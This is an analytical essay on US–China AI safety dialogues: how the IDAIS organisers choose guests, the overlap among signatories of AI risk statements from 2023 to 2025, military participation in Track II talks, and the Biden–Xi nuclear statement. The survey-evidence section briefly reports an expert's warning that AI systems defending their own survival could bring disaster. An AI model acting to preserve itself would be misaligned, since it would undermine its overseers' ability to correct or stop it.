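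The guide for organisers by Guest, Aird and Heide came out on 31 October 2023, the day CHAI released the Ditchley Park statement and nearly two weeks after the meeting, so the published text cannot have shaped the first guest list. But Heide, then a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, signed the statement and was its press contact. According to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, he and Conor McGurk helped develop the first dialogue and then founded the Safe AI Forum together. Heide became its executive director, and by June 2026 Tsinghua University was calling him its chief executive. Gleave joined the board when the Forum became independent, according to FAR.AI's *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). One of the guide's three authors has therefore run the series for most of its existence. This doesn't prove that he used the guide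 as a checklist, but the guide is the best public account of how the organisers think about invitations.

Guest and colleagues advise organisers to choose people who want to solve the issues under discussion, understand how hard those issues are and will keep to the dialogue's norms. They also recommend people who can look beyond official positions and have good connections to the groups the organisers hope to influence. They adapted these criteria from handbooks on Track II diplomacy, whose writers mainly had violent conflicts in mind.

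The criterion of wanting to solve the problem works differently in AI dialogues. At a workshop for Israelis and Palestinians, everyone agrees that there is a conflict, so wanting to end it is little evidence of a participant's other beliefs. But people disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A computer scientist who thinks the danger is imaginary can't want to solve it in the way the guide means, and so will probably fail the test. The agenda strengthens this effect, because the guide tells facilitators to keep participants on the subject of catastrophic or existential risk from AI systems that do not do what their makers intend.

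It also recommends against much discussion of military uses, on the grounds that people tend to see national security as zero-sum. This gives military officers and defence officials less reason to come. None of the 106 signatures has a military or defence title beside it. The guide lists cyberattacks as an example of a military use, so the London meeting came close to the subject the guide warns about. But according to the bilingual text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), the statement deals with attackers outside government, such as criminal groups and individuals. The signatories could agree on it without discussing hacking between the American and Chinese governments.

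Repeat invitations narrow the group further. The guide does not settle how much turnover is best. IDAIS has tended to invite people back, and the share of signatories who had signed before rose from 11 of 24 in Beijing to 21 of 32 in Shanghai.

### Connections and varied views

The guide also recommends well-connected participants, and IDAIS has done fairly well at attracting them. The signatories in Venice included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former California Supreme Court justice; and Ong Chen Hui, a serving official at Singapore's media and technology regulator. The organisers also arranged meetings with policymakers at three of the first four events. Many of the participants are therefore not the isolated academics that some critics take them to be.

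Both meetings in China included sessions with senior Chinese officials, but the organisers' accounts of the first four meetings record no session with serving American officials. Some may have been among the policymakers in Venice, most of whom the organisers did not name. There is little evidence that the meetings changed policy. After Venice, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as references in drawing up policy, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Zhang is well placed to know about China, but he is also a founder of the series, and he named no policy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about AI safety but that their immediate priority was innovation for economic growth. Officials with that priority could sincerely welcome a set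 of red lines but do little to implement them.

Guest and colleagues also recommend inviting people with diverse views of the other country, so that the group neither is nor appears to be all hawks or all doves. The lists give signatories' job titles but not their opinions of China or America, so they can't show whether IDAIS followed this advice. However, no signatory's title comes from a defence ministry, an intelligence service or an agency that enforces export controls, where one would first look for people who distrust the other side. This suggests the organisers found it easier to invite well-connected people than hawks.

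### When it makes sense to invite the like-minded

The organisers have better reasons for their choices than critics usually allow. The guide argues that if every possible harm from AI were on the agenda, participants could discuss each one only superficially. It also points to the international networks of experts that seem to have helped with nuclear arms control. It advises caution about inviting the unconvinced because its writers and people they know had repeatedly seen listeners respond to talk of large-scale AI risk by becoming more interested in building powerful AI quickly. A badly chosen guest might leave a safety dialogue and argue for building powerful AI faster. The guide acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal, but the reaction is easy to believe.

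These arguments hold for a working group, which needs members who are willing to do the work. People who are trying to define an early-warning threshold for dangerous models, or to work out how one country could check another's claims, will make little progress if they have to keep debating whether the danger is real. Such a group can produce a document like the Venice statement, with its fairly detailed scheme of thresholds, audits and monitoring, but a representative panel probably could not.

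They don't help when someone reads the resulting statement as a sample of scientific opinion. The guide says only that a public summary could show that "some experts" are concerned, and that these concerns are shared by experts in both the United States and China. Gardels went further after Venice, describing the statement as the first consensus among leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good, though most leading scientists from both regions did not attend. He also argued that only "disinterested scientists" could offset the power of the technology companies. Most of the Venice signatories fit that description, but they also included Bowman and the chief scientist of Zhipu AI.

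A meeting can attract mostly like-minded people even if the organisers don't choose who attends. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which Russell helped to found, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, and one attendee said it mainly drew people who were already committed. This is only one person's impression, but it is plausible because sceptics can choose not to attend. IDAIS would probably also draw mostly like-minded people if it were open to anyone.

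Changing the subject of the dialogues might do more to broaden participation than changing the invitations. The London statement is mostly about criminals and terrorists using AI to attack power grids or make pathogens, and it mentions loss of control only as one of the broader risks ahead. An intelligence officer who regards rogue AI as science fiction, or who thoroughly distrusts the other country, can still worry about an attack on a hospital. The four founders attended again, so the group was not entirely new, but London's subject gives future organisers a reason to invite people who would never have come to Ditchley Park.

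## The same names on AI risk statements from 2023 to 2025

Many people who signed the IDAIS statements also signed appeals about AI risk that other groups organised. Four such appeals, four IDAIS statements and a prominent scientific paper appeared between March 2023 and October 2025. A small circle of scientists signed most of these nine documents, so they amount to fewer than nine separate expressions of expert concern.

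### Nine statements in under three years

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised the first and last of these statements. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter, and the last was the *Statement on Superintelligence*, about AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, wrote the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a think tank, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" is a paper in the journal *Science*.

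| Date | Statement | Main demand | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Treat extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Over 370 at launch |
| October 2023 | IDAIS, Ditchley Park | Register powerful models; spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | 19 |
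| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Set red lines for AI development | 24 |
| May 2024 | Paper in *Science* | Regulate advanced AI; spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | 25 authors |
| September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | Prepare jointly for AI emergencies | 31 |
| July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Test advanced models; agree on red lines that outsiders can verify | 32 |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Over 300 people and 90 organisations |
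| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Ban its development until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | Over 700 at launch |

The launch figures come from TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) and AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Later totals for the superintelligence statement are much larger but inconsistent. FLI's page for the statement gives 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from another group's petition, while a different FLI page gives 134,015. Anyone can sign, so neither total is a good measure of support among experts.

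### Twelve people on most of the lists

Four sets of names are long enough to compare and consist mostly of scientists and public figures. They are the Center for AI Safety's list, the 58 people who signed any of the four IDAIS statements, the *Science* paper's 25 authors, and the 65 individuals the Global Call lists on its website. Twelve people appear in at least three of the four sets. The table also shows what is known about whether they signed FLI's two statements. A dash means that no signature was found, which does not necessarily mean the person refused to sign.

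| | Pause letter | AI Risk | IDAIS | *Science* paper | Red Lines | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stuart Russell | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gillian Hadfield | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Dawn Song | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
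| Andrew Yao | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Xue Lan | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Yi Zeng | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| Max Tegmark | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | organiser |
| Robert Trager | – | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| Dan Hendrycks | – | yes | yes | – | yes | – |

The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, business leaders and scientists call for AI pause* names Bengio and Russell as signatories of the pause letter, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) names Zeng. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that Yao and Zhang signed the superintelligence statement.

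The next table shows the overlap between each pair of lists, calculated as the number of shared names divided by the length of the shorter list. The list for the superintelligence statement contains the 33 signatories, excluding FLI staff, who are named in FLI's announcement, an FLI newsletter or Asia Business Daily.

| | IDAIS (58) | *Science* paper (25) | Red Lines (65) | Superintelligence (33) |
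|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk | 17/58 = 29% | 15/25 = 60% | 20/65 = 31% | 7/33 = 21% |
| IDAIS | | 9/25 = 36% | 13/58 = 22% | 7/33 = 21% |
| *Science* paper | | | 10/25 = 40% | 6/25 = 24% |
| Red Lines | | | | 9/33 = 27% |

These shares cover only the published names, and full lists would probably show more shared signatories. Some of the overlap is innocent, because organisers want famous scientists, there are few of them, and those who care about the subject will agree to sign more than once. But the texts overlap too. Six of the paper's authors had signed at Ditchley Park, and both documents propose spending at least a third of AI research budgets on safety, so the two proposals are not independent.

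Seventeen people are on both the Center for AI Safety's list and an IDAIS list, including Trager, the Carnegie Endowment's Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Anthropic's Sam Bowman. The Center's list gives no dates, but it has Trager in an earlier job in California, which suggests that he signed before he went to Beijing.

The link between the Chinese and Western signatories depends on very few people. On the Chinese side, they are Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng, three of whom are at Tsinghua University. Without these four, the *Science* paper would have one author based in mainland China, Gao Qiqi, and the Global Call would have none among its 65 named individuals. Their main Western counterparts are Bengio, Russell, Hinton, Hadfield and Song. Four of these nine people founded IDAIS.

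### What a repeated name adds

A signature is more informative the harder it was to predict. In May 2023, it was news that Ya-Qin Zhang, the dean of a Tsinghua institute, had signed a warning about extinction. By September 2025, Zhang had also founded a dialogue on the subject and co-written a paper about it, so it was easy to predict that he would sign the Global Call. His signature there shows that he had not changed his mind, but it is almost no help in estimating how many Chinese scientists agree with him.

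Repeated signatures can still show that someone's commitment has deepened. A scientist risks little by calling the risk of extinction a priority, but supporting a ban on superintelligence means asking for limits on work that companies in both countries are pursuing. Zhang went from the first position to the second, which is useful to know, though it is still one man's opinion.

Different people can also repeat one another. Suppose each signatory's opinion is a reading of how dangerous AI is, with some random error. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the average of *n* opinions has variance σ²/*n*. If the errors of any two signatories have an average correlation of ρ, because they read the same papers or trust the same colleagues, the variance of the average rises to

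(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The effective number of independent opinions is the number of unconnected people whose average would be equally precise. Setting σ² divided by that number equal to the expression above gives

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With twenty signatories and ρ = 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

| Average correlation ρ | 20 signatories | 700 signatories |
|---|---|---|
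| 0 | 20 | 700 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

These values of ρ are assumptions, since nobody has measured the correlation for these lists. But for any ρ above zero, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so adding hundreds of names from the same circle increases it very little.

Adding ten people who have never read the same literature as Bengio and Russell contributes more independent opinion than adding ten of their former students. If two groups of ten have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and 0.1 between them, the average correlation over all pairs is about 0.29, and the twenty people count for about 3.1 independent opinions. Twenty people from one group would count for about 1.9. The formula corrects only for dependence, not for the selection effect.

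Surveys of evidence can accidentally count the same people twice. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected American and Chinese statements about extreme risks and concluded that experts in the two countries seem to share an understanding of some of the dangers. They looked for statements that acknowledged such risks, and say they did not set out to describe the debate about whether the risks are real. Their Chinese evidence includes remarks by Zhang and Zeng, and their joint evidence includes two IDAIS statements that both men signed. They also quote Fang Binxing, a network security specialist at Guangzhou University, who warned in 2020 that AI systems defending their own survival could bring disaster. Fang is on none of the lists compared above, so his remark is better evidence of wider Chinese concern than another signature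 from Zhang.

### What signatories believed

For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter about their views. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not envisage the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The respondents worried about misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and the speed of development. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

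Only about a quarter of those contacted replied, and the students deliberately approached many people at MIT, so the proportions may not hold for other signatories. Even so, the finding contradicts both supporters of such letters who treat each signature as an endorsement of the text and critics who assume that everyone who signed already believed in catastrophe. The varied reasons for signing also suggest a lower ρ than the letter's single text implies.

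Five of the people whom Struckman and Kupiec name also signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, either when it came out two months later or afterwards: Vardi, Tegmark, Phillip Isola, Benjamin Rosman and Alessandro Saffiotti. Some may have grown more worried. A person can also think extinction deserves attention without expecting it. The sentence is short enough to allow that, which also makes it a poor measure of how much its signatories agree.

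Other evidence suggests a higher correlation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If studying the arguments persuades people, this pattern supports the worried scientists. But people who are already worried are also more likely to study the arguments. Either way, the signatories' opinions partly come from a shared body of writing. Familiarity with AI itself does not produce agreement. The same survey gives the example of Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton but puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero.

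### Who was new in 2025

Supporters have a good reply to the charge that the statements recycle names. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the superintelligence signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the prominent conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. It also lists Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. According to an FLI newsletter, seven former members of Congress from both parties also signed.

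Bannon and Beck are the clearest sign that the range of signatories widened. Former presidents and prime ministers are a weaker one, because the Center for AI Safety's 2023 list already included Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, and Baburam Bhattarai, a former prime minister of Nepal. Mary Robinson, the former Irish president who signed both of the 2025 statements, had signed the IDAIS text in Venice the year before. The Global Call did add others, including Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, Francisco Sagasti of Peru and Enrico Letta of Italy. Religious figures were not entirely new either, since the 2023 list included an official of the World Council of Churches.

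Counting first-time signatories tests the reply more directly. People count as new if they had not signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, an IDAIS statement or the *Science* paper, and were not known to have signed the pause letter. For the superintelligence statement, anyone named in the Global Call also counts as an earlier signatory.

| | Mainland China | Europe and North America | Elsewhere |
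|---|---|---|---|
| Red Lines, 65 named people | 0 new of 4 | 29 new of 51 | 8 new of 10 |
| Superintelligence, 33 named people | 0 new of 3 | 19 new of 29 | 0 new of 1 |

More than half of the named Western signatories were therefore new each time. The true share is probably lower, because organisers and journalists name the most famous and surprising people first, and a few apparent newcomers may have been missed in the pause letter's long list. Even so, the group of Western signatories widened too much for these counting problems to explain it.

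The newcomers don't strengthen the technical case, since a retired admiral or an evangelical pastor has no special knowledge of whether engineers can control an advanced AI system. They do show that concern has spread to people who share few other beliefs and probably came to this one separately. Their reasons also differ. Moore called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, and Kim spoke of the need for moral limits. In a poll that FLI published with the statement, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, which is consistent with a wider shift in the United States. FLI commissioned the poll to support a campaign, but the respondents, unlike the signatories, had not volunteered to support the statement.

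The public statements of 2025 named no new Chinese individuals. Apart from Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng, the only one named is a Peng Zhang on the superintelligence statement, presumably Zhipu AI's Zhang Peng, who had signed at IDAIS in Beijing. The pattern is similar for organisations. The Global Call's Chinese supporters include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and senior people from both had already signed at IDAIS. They also include an institute where Zeng is dean. The Shanghai AI Research Institute, another supporter, is an exception.

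New Chinese signatories have continued to join. The Center for AI Safety's list had three mainland Chinese names at launch and now has at least seven. The IDAIS meetings added 21 people who were not on that list, and the *Science* paper added one more. Six of the 21 joined in Shanghai in July 2025, including a co-founder of the AI company StepFun and two people from a research academy under the industry ministry. But IDAIS chooses its guests, and nearly all the newcomers work on AI or its governance. No Chinese counterpart of Bannon or Mullen has signed. The growth in signatures between 2023 and 2025 is therefore much better evidence about opinion in the West than about opinion in China.

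Lists of signatories may understate Chinese concern, because well-known people in China have more to lose by joining a foreign campaign than their counterparts in the United States do. The pause letter attracted a group of AI experts from mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Communications Today's *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*. The count of newcomers leaves out most of them.

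CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports an anonymous online survey from April 2023, which gives some idea of opinion among people who had not signed the letter. Of the 566 respondents in China, about 33% supported a six-month pause of some kind, 31% opposed one and 30% thought it would not work. Opposition was highest, at 46%, among those who worked on large models. Yet 91% of all respondents, and 81% of those working on large models, wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in services to society. Zeng, who had signed the letter, led the survey, and the respondents were not a random sample. If they were roughly typical, a joint statement about mandatory safety rules would reflect the views of far more people in China than one about a pause.

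## Military and intelligence participation in AI dialogues

Retired officers and former defence officials have taken part in at least two long-running series of dialogues about military AI, though serving ones hardly appear in the public record. The first four IDAIS statements carry no military or defence titles, which supports critics who say that security officials are missing from AI dialogues. But dialogues about military AI are a fairer test of that claim, because the guide that one of IDAIS's organisers co-wrote advises against dwelling on military uses.

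### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

The better documented series is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a Brookings webinar, CISS deputy director Xiao Qian said the series began with a request from Brookings in July 2019. After a session on AI at a Tsinghua conference, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, whether they could start a US–China dialogue on AI and national security.

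The first meeting took place in Beijing that October. Fu led the series with John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings. Fu and Allen (2020) wrote in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* that the group had met three times by December 2020, for a day each time. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, a later Tsinghua account by Xiao and Zhu (2024), wrongly calls Allen an admiral. The series was funded by the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, and the Berggruen Institute, which later co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice.

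Xiao and Zhu say that the teams kept meeting twice a year even when relations between the countries were at their worst. The teams met in third countries, or online during the pandemic. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds by June 2026, which fits that pace.

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, said in the webinar that the founders feared an arms race in which neither country understood what the other was doing. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. If American officers believed their Chinese counterparts were ignoring these failures, they would be tempted to cut corners on safety to keep up, and vice versa. Meserole thought the memos reduced this temptation because each team could see that the other understood the dangers.

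The teams also worked through imaginary incidents. Xiao and Zhu list scenarios about lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large language models that advise commanders in battle. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed many of the scenarios so that players could not tell which country had caused the accident. At some in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop an AI error from escalating a conventional war.

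In their work on vocabulary, CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the two sides reached a "joint interpretation" of 25, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024). The teams apparently agreed on which terms mattered and how each side understood them, but not on shared definitions. The Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) describes two parallel glossaries, one by each country's experts, and says that none of its definitions is official. The two sides still differed over how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence, which would matter a great deal in a treaty on autonomous weapons.

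### Who sits at the Brookings–Tsinghua table

Colin Kahl led the American delegation at the time of the webinar in January 2025. He had served under President Biden as undersecretary of defense for policy, one of the most senior civilian posts in the Pentagon. The CISS interim report names 17 people on the Chinese team. Two of them, Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, are retired senior colonels who used to work at the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Another member, Liu Chong, directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that Western analysts have long linked to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security.

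The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". They could be serving officers, or company employees or scholars who do not want their names on an American project. Either way, the published list is incomplete, and counts of security participants based on such lists will probably be too low.

The retired colonels do have links to the PLA, but probably not to its commanders. Xu was a research fellow and Zhang an associate professor, and neither title shows experience of running forces or buying weapons. On the American side, Allen had commanded the international force in Afghanistan and Kahl had helped set defence policy. If the named members are typical, the American members had held much more powerful posts than the Chinese members.

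CISS may make up for some of this through its institutional ties. Xiao and Zhu report that both think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. This is more contact with government than most dialogues disclose, and it may make some sessions Track 1.5. However, Xiao and Zhu do not say which departments sent observers or how senior the observers were. CISS also does commissioned research for Chinese ministries, and gives foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance as examples. A commission from the defence ministry would be better evidence that CISS's findings reach the PLA.

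Qi Haotian, a Peking University scholar on the Chinese team, wrote in the June 2026 report that Track II dialogues had already produced "tangible policy impact". But Qi gave no example, and said the next step was to break through bureaucratic barriers and get the experts' ideas into military decisions. The second remark is more credible because it is less flattering to the project.

Members also did not have to share the IDAIS founders' fears. At the webinar, the moderator, Ryan Hass, said that the Chinese participants had been more sceptical than the Americans about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every area. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, said that current methods would not produce it, but he still wanted humans to keep control of AI on the battlefield. Xiao said that both teams had thought from the start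 that governing autonomous weapons was extremely important, so they were not a random sample of security experts. Still, recruiting people who expect machines to take over cannot explain why people who doubt that superhuman AI is coming endorse human control of weapons.

### The talks that Jack Shanahan joined

A separate series met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official US-China AI talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* interviewed two of the American participants. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He joined the series in about 2020, just after leaving the military. The other was a former senior official who asked for anonymity.

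Before the trip, the American team met Pentagon officials from policy and emerging-technology offices, and it planned to meet them again afterwards to discuss the outcome. Few dialogues have left such clear evidence of two-way communication with a defence ministry. The anonymous participant described a more casual version, in which former officials tell old colleagues about the talks "over a beer" and hope that the Chinese do the same, though the Americans evidently had no way to check.

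The group began with definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, then moved on to how armed forces should test AI. In one exercise, a faulty algorithm caused a weapon from "Green-Land" to kill a pilot from "Blue-Land". Participants soon realized that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible could show how it had tested the system. The anonymous American thought this had persuaded the Chinese side to go beyond broad principles. Discussions were sometimes unpleasant. When a Chinese participant proposed a 75% safety level and the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, he asked, perhaps jokingly, whether that meant "One dead American?"

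DefenseScoop does not name the organisers or anyone from China, but two published documents allow a guess at who the organisers were. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation that mediates in conflicts, based its *Code of Conduct for AI-enabled military systems* on two years of consultation it convened among Chinese, American and other experts. The code matches the first phase of the work that Shanahan described. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), published by CNAS, the Washington think tank where Shanahan is now an adjunct fellow, matches the second. It summarises a white paper that experts from the United States, China, India and Europe completed in December 2024. Like the group in Thailand, these experts wanted standards for investigating serious accidents. CNAS refers readers to INHR, a non-governmental organisation, for the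 full text.

The two documents also describe their participants in almost the same words, as academics and former officials with military, diplomatic, intelligence, legal and other backgrounds. The Centre therefore probably convened at least the early meetings, and INHR was probably involved in the later ones. This evidence is not proof, and any Chinese host institution remains unknown.

The link to the PLA is also weaker here than in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. Both documents describe the American, Chinese and international participants as one group, so the former intelligence officials could in principle all have been Westerners. DefenseScoop's anonymous source called the man who made the remark about the dead American a "Chinese official", but he may have been retired, since the article also uses "official" for retired Americans.

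| Dialogue | Military or intelligence backgrounds | Evidence of serving officials |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, first four meetings | No military or defence titles among 106 signatures | Participants met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai |
| Brookings–Tsinghua | A retired American general, a former Pentagon policy chief and two retired PLA senior colonels | Both sides invited official observers; ranks unknown |
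| Talks that Shanahan joined | A retired American general; Chinese members unknown | American team met Pentagon offices before the talks in Thailand |

### Why serving officers stay away

Secrecy is the most obvious limit on military participation. Officers who know how well a targeting system works are not allowed to discuss it, and other officers have little to add. *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports that China's armed forces did not want to take up American requests for dialogue on military AI. As a result, the United States knew very little about how they test AI systems or try to prevent accidents. Scholars can discuss Chinese principles, but they cannot supply this information.

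Officers also have to worry that listeners will take their personal opinions for official policy. When asked at the Brookings webinar how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared, Schneider replied that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either side's military. She added that the United States had published policies on the subject, while the group was still waiting for similar documents from China. A serving Chinese officer who gave those details at an academic meeting would be announcing policy that the PLA had chosen not to publish.

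American law also limits military participation. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2000 forbids the secretary of defense to authorise military contacts with the PLA that would endanger national security by exposing it to certain subjects, including nuclear operations and surveillance. The act doesn't ban all contact, but a workshop on AI in nuclear command would need careful legal review if serving American officers attended.

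The PLA talks to Americans when China's leaders want it to. High-level communications, policy talks and meetings on safety at sea, suspended in 2022, had resumed by November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Because officers' contacts depend so heavily on the state of relations, they will seldom be free to join a think tank's workshop as private individuals. Even at official meetings on military AI, diplomats may represent the PLA's interests. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that an arms-control official from the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation to a 2026 summit on the subject.

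Military officers do attend some unofficial meetings on other subjects. Ryan (2024), in *Northeast Asia Rivals Come Together to Discuss Geopolitical Fault Lines*, describes a Track 1.5 dialogue in Tokyo in May 2024 whose 65 participants included military officers, government officials and academics. The United States, China, Russia, South Korea and Japan all took part. It was the dialogue's 32nd meeting and had a separate closed session for sharing defence information. So unofficial talks can attract serving officers if governments value the forum, and AI dialogues may be too new, or their subject too sensitive, for governments to value them in that way. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends inviting defence and foreign-policy representatives to future rounds as observers, which suggests that the four rounds it covers had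 few or none.

Intelligence staff would also expose themselves by attending under their own names, but they may attend anyway. The anonymous American in the Thailand talks assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans, and did not mind, because intelligence channels would carry their message to Beijing faster. If so, intelligence agencies are among the better-informed audiences for these dialogues, though they contribute little to the discussion.

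Former officers can provide some of what serving officers would. They know how a command post works, which proposals an admiral would reject, and whom to call afterwards. However, their knowledge goes out of date, and military AI has changed greatly since Shanahan left the Pentagon. They also have no authority to make commitments. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson), a joint paper by members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Kahl suggests that the United States and China notify each other of exercises that involve AI and exchange their principles for testing it. Only the armed forces can send such notices, though Kahl can draft the form for them.

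Some proposals would move part of the work of unofficial dialogues into official channels. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing government dialogue that draws on the two militaries' talks on safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when they are regular and narrow in scope, and when both sides see some value in them.

### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

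On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Peru, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. Of the two countries' official commitments on AI, this one is the most likely to have started in an unofficial dialogue.

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had reached the same position at least seven months earlier. The Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in April 2024, reports a common understanding that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Schneider recalled that the first scenarios had included AI and nuclear use, and that the participants turned out to be willing to discuss it. However, the two accounts that CISS published in April 2024 do not mention any understanding on nuclear weapons.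 The Chinese team may have thought the subject too delicate to publicise, or may have considered it less important than the Americans did.

Participants differ in how much credit they take. Kahl said at the webinar that the dialogue had identified this area of agreement and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. He was claiming that the dialogue came first, more than that it caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, went much further, saying that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". His claim is hard to believe because the glossaries came out in August 2024, after the teams had already reported their understanding, and the American one has no entry on the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Thailand group's anonymous member made a rival claim about influence on a summit, believing that AI would not have been on the agenda when Biden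 and Xi met in November 2023 without Track II dialogues.

The statement has several other explanations. Human control was already American policy, since the Biden administration had promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match the commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made. The White House readout presents the leaders' discussion of AI as building on the official talks and on the two countries' support for each other's UN resolutions. There were also other unofficial channels. Fu Ying has recalled that Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, discussed the future risks of AI at a roundtable in Beijing in 2019, according to China-US Focus.

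The timing also favoured an agreement. The meeting was Biden's last with Xi as president, and official nuclear arms talks, which had briefly resumed a year before, had stalled. Both governments had reason to want an agreement that required no inspections or changes to weapons. Leaders who have spent their careers gathering power are also unlikely to want a machine to make their most important decision.

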